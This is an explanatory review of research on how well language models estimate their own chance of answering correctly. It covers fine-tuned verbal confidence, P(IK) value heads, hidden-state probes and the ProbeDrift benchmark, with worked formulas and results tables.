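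On MMLU, the unseen task, which differs from trivia in content and format, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on MMLU also jumped from 54.2% to 77.4%, which training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to explain. The fine-tuned model wrote its answers differently, and Cacioli had to use another program to read them. Cacioli also stresses that the successful version was an unplanned follow-up with one model and one training run.

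### Other fields and other ways of asking

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used similar training on larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They also sampled several answers to each question, but then checked how often answers with a given level of agreement were right and used that accuracy as the target. For example, if answers that appeared in nine samples out of ten were right only 60% of the time, the target would be about 60%.

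This step accounted for nearly half of the improvement in calibration. On new questions from the training datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE was 0.41 to 0.75 before training, 0.23 to 0.40 after training without the step, and 0.04 to 0.08 after training with it. The step barely changed the AUROC. Like the correction that Tian and colleagues applied to confidence phrases, it requires questions with known answers and may not suit another field.

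The training questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The unseen tasks were TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). Some of these covered subjects that were also in the training questions. MMLU-Pro includes questions on health, and TruthfulQA, like TriviaQA, tests general knowledge.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied what they asked. Some models learned to state a confidence for a single answer. Others learned to compare two questions and choose the one they were more likely to get right, and a third group learned both. These are GPT-4.1-mini's results when it had to state a number:

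| | TruthfulQA, ECE | MetaMedQA, ECE | LegalBench, ECE | TruthfulQA, AUROC | MetaMedQA, AUROC | LegalBench, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Trained to state a number | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Trained to compare questions | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Trained on both | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

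Training the model to state a probability improved the AUROC in all three unseen fields, but only by 0.04 to 0.06. Calibration improved in medicine and law and got worse on TruthfulQA. The untrained model mostly stated probabilities between 85% and 95%, which happened to be fairly well calibrated on TruthfulQA, so training that lowered its confidence probably overcorrected there.

A model trained only to compare its confidence across questions got no better at stating its confidence as a number, as the table shows, and a model trained only to state numbers got no better overall at comparing. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two separate routines rather than drawing on a single sense of uncertainty. But the results would look much the same if the model had one underlying signal and each kind of training taught it only one way to report that signal.

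Training on both tasks gave the best AUROC in all three fields and the best calibration in medicine and law. Llama 3.1 70B also gave better numerical confidence estimates after joint training, but it was worse at comparing questions than a model trained only on comparisons.

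## Training a value head to predict success

A model that states its confidence in words mostly uses a few high numbers. A value head avoids this problem because it is a small extra output layer that computes a score anywhere between 0 and 1 from the model's hidden state. Kadavath and colleagues trained one to predict P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, before the model proposes an answer. The head was very well calibrated on trivia, the task it was trained on. On other tasks, its scores still separated the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, to varying degrees, but the probabilities were often badly off and mostly too low.

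### Thirty answers and thirty labels

The training data come from the model's own attempts at questions with known answers. The procedure has six steps:

1. Sample 30 answers to a question at temperature 1.
2. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
3. Turn the 30 grades into 30 training examples. Each example contains the question, without any answer, and a label: "IK" (I know) for a right answer or "IDK" (I don't know) for a wrong one.
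4. Add the value head to the model.
5. Train the head and all of the model's own weights to predict the labels, using the cross-entropy loss at the last token of the question.
6. Given a new question, run the model over it once and read the head's score at the last token.

In its simplest form, a head multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result to a probability:

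$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln q$ for an "IK" label and $-\ln(1-q)$ for an "IDK" label. If $k$ of the 30 answers are right, the average loss over the question's 30 examples is

$$L(q) = -\frac{k}{30}\ln q - \left(1 - \frac{k}{30}\right)\ln(1-q)$$

The average loss is lowest when the head's output $q$ equals $k/30$, the fraction of the 30 sampled answers that are correct. Suppose the model gets a question right 20 times and wrong 10 times. The question then appears in the training set 20 times with the label "IK" and 10 times with the label "IDK". The average loss is 0.69 if the head outputs 0.5, 0.64 if it outputs two thirds, and 0.84 if it outputs 0.9, so training moves the output toward two thirds. Kadavath and colleagues describe this as a convenient way to approximate a soft label (a fraction) with many hard ones (yes or no).

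The fraction is only an estimate. If the model's true success rate on a question is two thirds, the share of right answers among 30 samples will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. A single sample is far less informative. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared single attempts at TriviaQA questions with success rates over many attempts, using the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The success rates ranged from 0 to 1 both for questions the model got wrong on the single attempt and for questions it got right.

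Hard labels also make training steps noisy, since a step may include some of a question's "IK" examples but none of its "IDK" ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that the head needed unusually large batches of 7,680 examples to learn well.

TriviaQA's grader compares an answer's text with a list of accepted answers, so it may reject a correct answer in the wrong format. To prevent this, the researchers put ten other trivia questions with their answers before each question. They did the same for most of the other tasks, and for GSM8K's math problems the ten examples included written reasoning.

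Training changes all of the model's weights, so the labels describe the model as it was before training. A developer would have to keep the original model to answer the questions, or check that training had not changed its answers. A probe doesn't have this problem, because training it doesn't change the model's weights.

### What a score before the answer is good for

Reading P(IK) takes one pass over the question, which is much cheaper than writing an answer and then checking it. A developer can use it to decide whether to have the model answer at all, or how many attempts a question deserves. If a model's chance of success on a question is $p$ and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

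$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For the question with a success rate of two thirds, three attempts give a 96% chance of at least one right answer.

This calculation requires the success rate. Yang and colleagues tested how well knowing for certain whether a single sampled answer is right predicts the result of repeated attempts. For Qwen3-8B on 500 competition mathematics problems, the mean squared error was 0.05 for one attempt and grew to 0.15 for 64 attempts. Predictions from the success rate had almost no error. Even a perfect P(True) would therefore be a poor substitute for P(IK) here, because it describes one answer rather than the model's overall chance of success.

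A high P(IK) does not always mean that the model knows something. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the arithmetic experiments with GPT-3, with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. Seventy-four of those numbers are composite, meaning products of smaller whole numbers, so a model that picks one at random will be right about three times in four, even if it has no idea what "composite" means. A P(IK) of 0.74 would accurately forecast its success, but it would be misleading to call this "I know". Yes-or-no questions have the same problem, since a guess is right half the time.

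A value head might also predict success by learning which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues investigated this by comparing two models.

### The version in words

Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model without a value head, to answer the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage such as 0%, 10% or 20%. They hoped this version would adapt to a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which had worked well for P(True). Early experiments showed no major gains, so they continued with the value head, though they thought the verbal version was worth trying again.

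Newer models can give such a figure without special training, but the quality varies widely. Yang and colleagues asked three models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, using seven sets of questions, and compared the replies with the share of right answers among 100 samples. The replies of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had Brier scores between 0.02 and 0.19. Those of Qwen3-8B had scores between 0.05 and 0.47, and were worse than random numbers between 0 and 1 on three hard sets: SimpleQA, GPQA and problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

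### From trivia to other tasks

The main test of transfer compares two value heads on the 52-billion-parameter model. Kadavath and colleagues trained one on TriviaQA alone and the other on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada (missing words in stories) and Python functions. They trained neither on GSM8K. A program generated the arithmetic questions, which ranged from adding one-digit numbers to multiplying three-digit ones. The Python functions came from public code on GitHub. The model received the beginning of a file and a description of the next function, and had to write a function that passed the project's own tests.

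| | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (unseen by both) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

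The Brier scores in this table are a little unusual because they compare P(IK) with a yes-or-no label, which counts a question as known if more than half of the model's samples are right. For the question with 20 right answers out of 30, the label is 1, so a P(IK) of two thirds has a squared error of 0.11 even though it equals the success rate. Yang and colleagues compare the score with the success rate itself, which would give the same prediction an error of 0. Comparing it with the grade of one random answer would give an average error of 0.22. Brier scores for P(IK) from different papers can therefore differ a lot even when the predictions are equally good. A constant score of 0.5 still gets 0.25 against yes-or-no labels, so 0.25 is still a fair baseline for this table.

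On trivia, the three additional tasks did no harm, and both measures improved slightly.

On arithmetic, the trivia-trained head ranked the questions well but gave inaccurate probabilities. The good ranking may be largely due to the choice of questions. Calculations with longer numbers are harder, so a head could score "4 plus 9" above "423 times 740" by using the length of the numbers, without more detailed information about the model's abilities.

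The trivia-trained head failed worst on Lambada, where it gave uniformly low scores. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. A Brier score that high would result, for example, if 70% of the questions counted as known and the head gave every question a score of 0.23. The head also ranked the questions poorly, so raising all the scores would have solved only part of the problem. Training on Lambada itself fixed both the low scores and the poor ranking, which shows that the model could learn to predict its success on these passages but had not learned to do so from trivia.

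The trivia-trained head had a better Brier score on Python functions than on arithmetic, even though it was much worse at ranking the functions. Differences in base rate can produce this pattern. For example, if 21% of the functions counted as known, predicting 0.21 for every function would give a Brier score of about 0.166, close to the head's 0.164.

The AUROC is therefore the better measure of how well the head's training on trivia carried over to other tasks. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The trivia-trained head's improvement over that score was 88% of the four-task head's improvement on arithmetic, 49% on Python functions and 30% on Lambada.

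### What more training tasks did for GSM8K

The four-task head had trained on the tasks in the first four rows. GSM8K was the only task that neither head had trained on, so its row is the best evidence on whether more varied training improves transfer. AUROC rose there from 0.624 to 0.752, a substantial gain in ranking.

The improvement in the Brier score, from 0.200 to 0.121, is harder to interpret because the model got most of the problems wrong. If one problem in eight counted as known, a head that gave every problem a score of 0 would have a Brier score of 0.125, about the same as the four-task head, without showing which problems the model could solve. Few problems had a success rate above one half, so the researchers lowered the threshold to a quarter for some analyses.

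The four-task head was still miscalibrated on GSM8K, although less so than the trivia-trained head. It was overconfident, whereas the trivia-trained head had been mostly underconfident. Raising a head's scores on every unseen task is therefore not a reliable correction. The trivia-trained head was underconfident on most of the other tasks, but raising the four-task head's scores on GSM8K would have increased its error.

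The experiment can't show whether the four-task head did better because its training questions were more varied or because they included arithmetic, which GSM8K problems require. A head trained on trivia and arithmetic alone might have done nearly as well. Separating these explanations would require training heads on several combinations of tasks and testing them on more than one unseen task.

Larger models transferred better. As the models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the AUROC of the trivia-trained heads generally rose on arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions. Calibration also tended to improve, though it remained very poor on Lambada. The researchers tested only the largest model on GSM8K because the problems were so hard.

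### Articles and hints

The heads generalized rather well to one kind of unfamiliar prompt. They were trained on questions alone, but P(IK) also responded sensibly when the prompt included material that would help the model answer.

One test question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The 52-billion-parameter model gave this a P(IK) of 18%. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The article's first sentence contains the state and the date, so the model only had to find the answer in the text rather than recall it.

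Kadavath and colleagues repeated this with many TriviaQA questions, which come with relevant Wikipedia articles. They cut the longest articles to 7,000 tokens to fit them in the prompt. On average, adding an article raised P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text.

It is encouraging that the scores moved in the right direction, but this doesn't show that they were accurate. Checking whether 78% was the right value for the rodeo question would require knowing how often the model answers it correctly with the article in the prompt. The head might also have been responding partly to overlap in wording, since every article was relevant to its question. The rodeo article, for instance, repeats most of the question's key words.

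The hint experiment has a better control. It used GSM8K, which none of the heads had trained on, and added part or all of a worked solution to each problem. Showing more of the solution generally raised P(IK). The effect was more consistent for the four-task head than for the trivia-trained one, especially with partial hints. A complete solution includes the final answer, so with a full hint the model needs to do hardly any mathematics.

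The researchers then gave the four-task head two kinds of unhelpful hint. Bad hints were the model's own step-by-step solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints were solutions to other problems. Good hints led to higher P(IK) scores than bad ones, and irrelevant hints lowered the score, so the head was responding to more than the presence of a hint or a page of calculations. But Kadavath and colleagues note that bad hints partly fooled the model. These hints were plausible mistakes with the right topic and numbers, and the model had written them itself. It had similar trouble with P(True), where its own wrong answers were harder to recognize than wrong options written by others.

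These results indicate that the head learned more than which trivia topics the model knew, since an article in the prompt should otherwise have made little difference. P(IK) increased when either the model's training or the prompt could supply the answer. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that how models store what they learned in training may be connected to how they use information in the prompt.

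### Other models and other training tasks

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(IK) on only five kinds of task with sampled answers, and they describe their findings on transfer as limited in power and scope. They used unreleased Anthropic models, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the same models. These were also base models, and the team expected models with preference training to be less well calibrated.

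Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, applied the same idea to an open-weight base model, Qwen-14B. They too trained the whole model along with the head, but labeled each question using a single sampled answer instead of thirty. They turned multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions by showing the model one option and asking whether it was correct. P(IK) is then the probability that the model will judge the option correctly.

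They trained one head on ARC, a set of school science questions, and tested it on five other tasks against heads trained on those tasks. Winogrande, one of the five, tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

| | Trained on the same task, AUROC | Trained on ARC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.921 | 0.893 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 0.851 | 0.790 |
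| CosmosQA (reading and common sense) | 0.880 | 0.799 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.734 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.693 | 0.477 |

The ARC-trained head lost only 0.03 on SciQ, which is very similar to ARC, but 0.22 on the very different math problems in GSM8K, where its AUROC was slightly worse than guessing. Lang and colleagues describe the overall results as decent generalization, which is reasonable for the first three tasks in the table but not for mathematics. Part of the drop could come from difficulty rather than dissimilarity, because Winogrande and GSM8K were also much harder for the model than the science and reading questions.

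It is also unclear exactly what this head predicts. Lang and colleagues give six examples of its scores on SciQ. The three questions that scored 99.6% all show a correct option, such as "cancer" for the disease that results from an unregulated cell cycle. The three that scored around 13% all show a wrong option that sounds nearly right, such as "acid snow" where the answer is acid rain. Lang and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that near misses are harder to judge, and they may well be. But a head that simply gave high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones would produce the same results.

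The transferred scores were still useful. Lang and colleagues wanted to train a strong model on a task for which they had only a weaker model's labels, many of them wrong. When the strong model's P(IK) was above 0.8, they used its answer as the label. Otherwise they used the weaker model's label, adjusted to agree better with the labels of similar questions. The head had trained on ARC, not on the new task. Leaving out the P(IK) step lowered the strong model's final accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on SciQ, 1.1 on BoolQ and 2.5 on CosmosQA. The ranking had transferred best on these three tasks, so the results don't show that the method would work for mathematics.

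Giving a predictor more information does not remove the problem. The classifier that Damani and colleagues compared with RLCR saw the complete reasoning and answer before giving a score. When trained on mathematics, it had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics but 0.55 on the unseen tasks, so what it had learned about mathematical solutions was almost useless for judging other answers. When trained on HotpotQA, it had an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.58 on the unseen tasks.

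Changing the loss did not reliably help either. Damani and colleagues trained one version of the classifier with cross-entropy, as Kadavath and colleagues had done, and another with the squared error that defines the Brier score. On unseen tasks, cross-entropy gave the lower ECE after training on HotpotQA (0.24 against 0.33), but squared error did after training on mathematics (0.27 against 0.33). The two performed almost identically on the tasks they were trained on, so a developer with data from only one task would have had no good way to choose between them.

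Damani and colleagues suggest some reasons why RLCR transferred better than these classifiers. The model trained with RLCR writes about its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. Its accuracy also changes during training, so it has to keep adjusting its confidence and cannot rely on fixed associations. Because the same model solves the problem and rates the solution, it can use what it computed while solving. A value head on the answering model would share this last advantage, but it learns from a fixed set of labels and writes nothing. Of these reasons, Damani and colleagues tested only the effect of writing, which accounted for a small part of the improvement.

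*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that separate models trained to predict success could improve calibration within the training domain but did not consistently do so on unseen programming and factual questions. Its own method, CoCA, has the model state its confidence before it answers, and trains the confidence and the answer together. CoCA generally achieved good calibration and discrimination across the tasks and model sizes tested, without a separate predictor.

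## Probes on hidden states tested across tasks

A probe takes less compute to train than a value head, because the model itself needs no training. The developer saves some of the hidden states the model computes anyway, labels each one by whether the model's answer was right, and fits a small classifier to them.

Probes usually rank answers fairly well on the task they were trained on. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability carries over to other tasks, partly because some studies tested probes on tasks much more similar to the training data than others did.

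### A direction from two averages

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest classifiers possible. They run a question through the model and save the hidden state at its last token, before the model has written anything. The model then answers, always choosing the most probable next token, and they grade the answer. They average the hidden states for the questions the model got right, average those for the questions it got wrong, and subtract:

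$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad s(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $w$ is the vector from the average wrong case to the average right one, $\mu$ is the midpoint between those averages, and $h$ is the hidden state for a new question. The score $s$ measures how far $h$ lies along the direction of $w$.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then $w$, the difference between the averages, is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). If a new question has the hidden state (3.5, 3), subtracting the midpoint gives (1, 2), so its score is (1×3 + 2×4)/5 = 2.2. A positive score means the hidden state is closer to the average for right answers.

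The difference of means takes a single calculation, whereas a value head is trained in many small steps along with the model. Once the hidden states are saved, fitting it takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. About 2,560 questions gave as good a direction as the full 48,540, and even 160 gave a usable one.

A probe is limited to information already in the hidden state, and a linear probe like this one can use only what a weighted sum can extract. Training the whole model can rearrange the hidden states so that the information is easier to extract.

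A score of 2.2 is also not a probability. A developer would need labeled answers, ideally from the task at hand, to convert it into one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report the AUROC of the unconverted scores, so their main results measure discrimination but not calibration.

### From trivia to cities, medals and mathematics

This study, the closest open replication of the P(IK) experiments, covers six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers fitted each model's direction on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other question sets. Three cover facts: the country a city is in, the year a notable person was born, and the country that won a given Olympic event. The other two are simple arithmetic and GSM8K. None is multiple-choice, so lucky guesses were rare.

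They compared the direction with two other scores. One was the confidence percentage that the model stated before answering. The other came from a predictor that used only the question's text. A separate OpenAI model turned each question into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and the researchers trained a classifier on the TriviaQA embeddings to predict whether the tested model would answer correctly. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

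| | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 |
| Cities | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| Arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 |

The probe's ranking carried over well to the other factual questions and was even better on cities than on trivia. For the 70B model, stated confidence beat the probe on arithmetic and GSM8K, but for the five smaller models the probe was ahead on arithmetic by a wide margin. The 70B model also had the best result on medals, where the other models' AUROCs were between 0.586 and 0.680.

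The text-only predictor's results show how in-distribution testing can mislead. A more flexible version, built from decision trees, beat the probe on TriviaQA for all six models. For Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was 0.853 on TriviaQA but only 0.608 on cities and 0.501 on medals. A developer who tested only on trivia questions would have chosen this version, even though the probe did better on every other factual task. The comparison also suggests that the hidden states contain useful information beyond the wording of the question.

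No method worked well on GSM8K. Across the six models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.499 and 0.601. The value head that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia had also ranked answers to arithmetic problems much better than answers to these word problems. The prompt made the problems especially hard here because its examples gave only a final number, with no reasoning, and the models got between 10.7% and 44.3% of them right. The result therefore applies to models answering without written working, which is not how people would normally use them for mathematics.

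A few models replied "I don't know" to some factual questions, even though the prompt asked for an answer, and these questions had the lowest scores of all. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction represents confidence. But they had counted those replies as wrong when they fitted the direction, so it may have picked up signs of an upcoming refusal as well as a mistake. Some of its success on factual questions may therefore come from detecting refusals rather than what the model knows.

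Training on TriviaQA also helped. It covers many topics, so a direction fitted to it is less likely to rely on a quirk of one kind of question. Directions fitted to one of the narrower datasets transferred well in some cases but not others, and most of them were nearly unrelated to each other.

### A good ranking with a useless cutoff

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also turned the scores into yes-or-no predictions, using a cutoff chosen on the training data. These predictions are closer to how a developer would use a probe, but they transferred much less well than the scores.

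On the city questions, the trivia direction for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.840, but predictions made with the trivia cutoff had an accuracy of 0.500, compared with 0.774 for a probe fitted to city questions. These accuracies seem to give right and wrong answers equal weight, since values of almost exactly 0.5 also appear on GSM8K, where some models failed nearly nine problems in ten. Practically all the city questions must therefore have fallen on the same side of the cutoff.

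The ranking itself was good enough for much better predictions. If no cutoff has an accuracy above $a$, the curve that defines the AUROC can never rise more than $2a - 1$ above the diagonal, which limits the area beneath it:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - 2(1-a)^2$$

An AUROC of 0.840 therefore guarantees that some cutoff would have had an accuracy of at least 0.72. But finding that cutoff requires city questions with known answers.

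The same thing happened with Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where the AUROC was 0.835 and the accuracy 0.520. But with Mistral 7B on cities, the trivia cutoff worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task (0.771 against 0.811). A developer could not have predicted from the trivia data which result to expect.

### Five degrees of distance

Other researchers had already reported worse transfer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that probes rarely beat untrained confidence scores on unseen data. Several later papers claimed that their probes transferred well. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), Stacey, Orgad and colleagues surveyed this literature and found that no two papers had used the same combination of unseen datasets. More than half had tested only one kind of shift, and 46% had not compared their probes with a strong untrained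 score.

They built a common test, ProbeDrift, and trained more than 2,000 probes for it and the related experiments. The probes read the model after it has answered, so they score a particular answer, as P(True) does. Each probe trains on 1,800 examples, and only the source of the examples changes. For a probe tested on SciQ, the five sources are:

1. SciQ itself.
2. A mix of nine other datasets, including TriviaQA and MMLU, with 200 examples from each.
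3. One other set of questions, on medicine.
4. Three sets of texts to summarize.
5. One set of conversations to summarize.

The test sets include three with short answers, averaging about two words (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA, which asks questions about a passage), and three with long answers, averaging about 37 words. Two of the long-answer sets require summaries of news articles, and for these the roles of question answering and summarization are reversed.

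Long answers are often partly right, so the researchers graded each answer between 0 and 1. For most experiments they used AlignScore, a program that estimates how well a text agrees factually with a reference answer. The AUROC needs a plain right or wrong, so they used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. To compute it, one discards answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and plots the average grade of those that remain. If the confidence score is any good, the average rises. The PRR compares the area $A$ under this curve with the areas for a random order and for the best possible order:

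$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for one that is worse than random. Take four answers that are, from least to most confident, wrong, right, wrong and right. The average grade starts at 0.50 and becomes 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00 as answers are discarded one at a time, least confident first. These four values average 0.67. Discarding both wrong answers first would give 0.50, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00, which average 0.79, while discarding in random order would give 0.50 on average. The PRR divides the ranking's gain over random, 0.17, by the perfect ranking's gain, 0.29, which gives about 0.57. The AUROC of the same ranking is 0.75. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores.

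The table gives the average PRR for a small neural network whose input is a hidden state from the middle of the model, averaged over the answer's tokens.

| Training examples | Llama 3.1 8B, short answers | Gemma 2 9B, short answers | Llama 3.1 8B, long answers | Gemma 2 9B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mix of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
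| One dataset, same kind of task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different kind of task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different kind of task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| *Sequence probability, no training* | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

For short answers, sequence probability did better than this probe on every unseen task. With Gemma, it did better even when the probe was trained on the test dataset. Other designs did better on their own task, but only one result on unseen data beat sequence probability. It came from a method that combined sequence probability with a measure of how unusual the hidden states were, which scored 0.59 for Llama after training on the mix. After training on one dataset from the same kind of task, the method's score fell to −0.14.

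The shifts don't get steadily harder down the table. Training on medical questions gave worse results for both models than training on summaries, even though the medical set involves the same kind of task as the test. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings differ in several ways at once, including the variety of the data, the length of the answers, the subject and the difficulty. When they trained the Llama probe five times on several summarization datasets and tested it on SciQ, the PRR had a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging over several test sets reduces this chance variation, but a gap of 0.03 between two rows is still too small to mean much.

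These results look much worse than those for the trivia direction, which had an AUROC of 0.880 on cities. The baselines explain part of the difference. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues wanted a score before the model answered, so they could not compute the answer's probability and compared the probe with weaker baselines. Their training set was also broad, and their factual test sets were fairly close to it.

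### Long answers depend on the grader

Sequence probability is no alternative to probes for long answers, because it ranks them no better than random. None of the other untrained scores that Stacey and colleagues tried did much better, with average PRRs of at most 0.10.

The probes' collapse on long answers depends partly on how the answers are graded. When GPT-5 rather than AlignScore graded the Llama answers, the same probe had a PRR of 0.33 on its own task and 0.08 to 0.14 on the others. Using GPT-5's grades for training as well made a bigger difference. On PubmedQA, a set of medical research questions, the PRR was then 0.69 after training on the same dataset, 0.31 after training on the mix and 0.46 after training on summaries.

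These higher numbers don't simply mean that the probe improved, because when AlignScore graded the answers, the probe trained on GPT-5's grades had a PRR of −0.08 on PubmedQA itself. The two graders evidently rank long answers differently, and a probe learns to predict the grades it was trained on.

There is some reason to trust GPT-5's grades more than AlignScore's, because they agreed more with one of the researchers, who compared pairs of answers without seeing any grades. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), GPT-5 scored 0.94 on trivia and 0.52 on news summaries, while AlignScore scored 0.84 and 0.32. With only 50 pairs per dataset, the uncertainty is large. Still, the near-zero results for long answers may be due as much to the grades as to the hidden states.

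For short answers, the choice of grader matters less. With GPT-5 grading, the Llama probe's PRR was 0.68 on its own task and between 0.31 and 0.55 on the others. The decline is smaller than with AlignScore, especially after training on summaries, but it remains. (The 0.57 for sequence probability comes from AlignScore's grades, so it is not a fair comparison for these numbers.)

### Choices that only matter on unseen tasks

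Many design choices hardly affect a probe's score on its training task but greatly affect its score on other tasks. The next table shows the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA.

| Hidden state used | Same dataset | Mix of other datasets | Different kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.51 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
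| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Middle layer, last token before the answer | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The choice of layer had the largest effect on transfer, probably because the last layers prepare the next word, so their hidden states depend more on the form of the text. Five of the six models tested showed the same pattern. In the sixth, Qwen 2.5 3B, somewhat later layers transferred best.

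The trivia direction gives independent support. For Llama 3.3 70B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose layer 76 of 80 because it worked best on TriviaQA. At layer 32, the AUROC would have been 0.979 instead of 0.835 on arithmetic and 0.625 instead of 0.499 on GSM8K. They could know this only from the results on those tasks, but a rule of thumb to prefer middle layers would have led them toward a better choice.

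Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer worked about as well as using the last token's when the probe was trained on the same dataset or on the mix, and better when it was trained on a different kind of task. Reading the hidden state before the answer, which is necessary to predict success in advance as P(IK) does, was worse in every case.

More elaborate classifiers did little to improve transfer. Small neural networks with two to five layers all transferred about equally well, and so did a far more complex attention-based design once it used the same hidden states. The fitting procedure mattered for linear probes. Averaged over both models, a linear probe trained in small steps had a PRR of 0.26 on a different kind of task, while one computed exactly from the training data had a PRR of 0.05. The exact solution probably overfits the training data, since the hidden states contain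 more numbers than there are training examples.

More data did not solve the problem either. The middle-layer probe's PRR on a different kind of task was 0.30 with the original number of examples, 0.17 with twice as many and 0.32 with four times as many. Stacey and colleagues also tested a ready-made probe trained on 10,000 examples with labels for individual names and facts. The model had been trained further along with this probe. The probe's average PRR was 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones.

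### Backing off to sequence probability

If a probe is better on familiar answers and sequence probability is better on unfamiliar ones, a developer can combine them according to how familiar an answer is. Stacey and colleagues propose a simple method for doing this, Hybrid Back-Off.

It measures familiarity by the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance between the answer's hidden state and the average of the training examples, adjusted for how much the training examples vary in each direction. A difference of 2 counts for a lot in a direction where they hardly vary and for little in one where they vary widely. The method then ranks the new answer's distance among those of the training examples and divides the rank by the number of examples plus one. This gives a number $R$ between 0 and 1. The weight on sequence probability is

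$$W = \begin{cases} R + 0.5 & \text{if } R \le 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } R > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

and the probe gets the remaining $1 - W$. For an answer that is farther out than 20% of the training examples, sequence probability gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe 0.3. Because the two scores have different scales, the method first replaces each with its rank among all the test answers.

This rule is very cautious. Even on the probe's own task, about half of the answers should have an $R$ above 0.5, and for these the rule gives the probe no weight. The probe's average weight across all answers on that task is only about one eighth. Still, for short answers from Llama, the combination had a PRR of 0.66 when trained and tested on the same dataset, better than either the probe (0.63) or sequence probability (0.57) alone. After training on the mix of other datasets, the combination had a PRR of 0.61.

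On the three more distant settings, the combination had a PRR of 0.57, the same as sequence probability. The method detected that the answers were unfamiliar and stopped using the probe. This kept the probe from doing harm, but what the probe had learned did not transfer. With Gemma, the combination was slightly worse than sequence probability after training on the mix (0.61 against 0.64).

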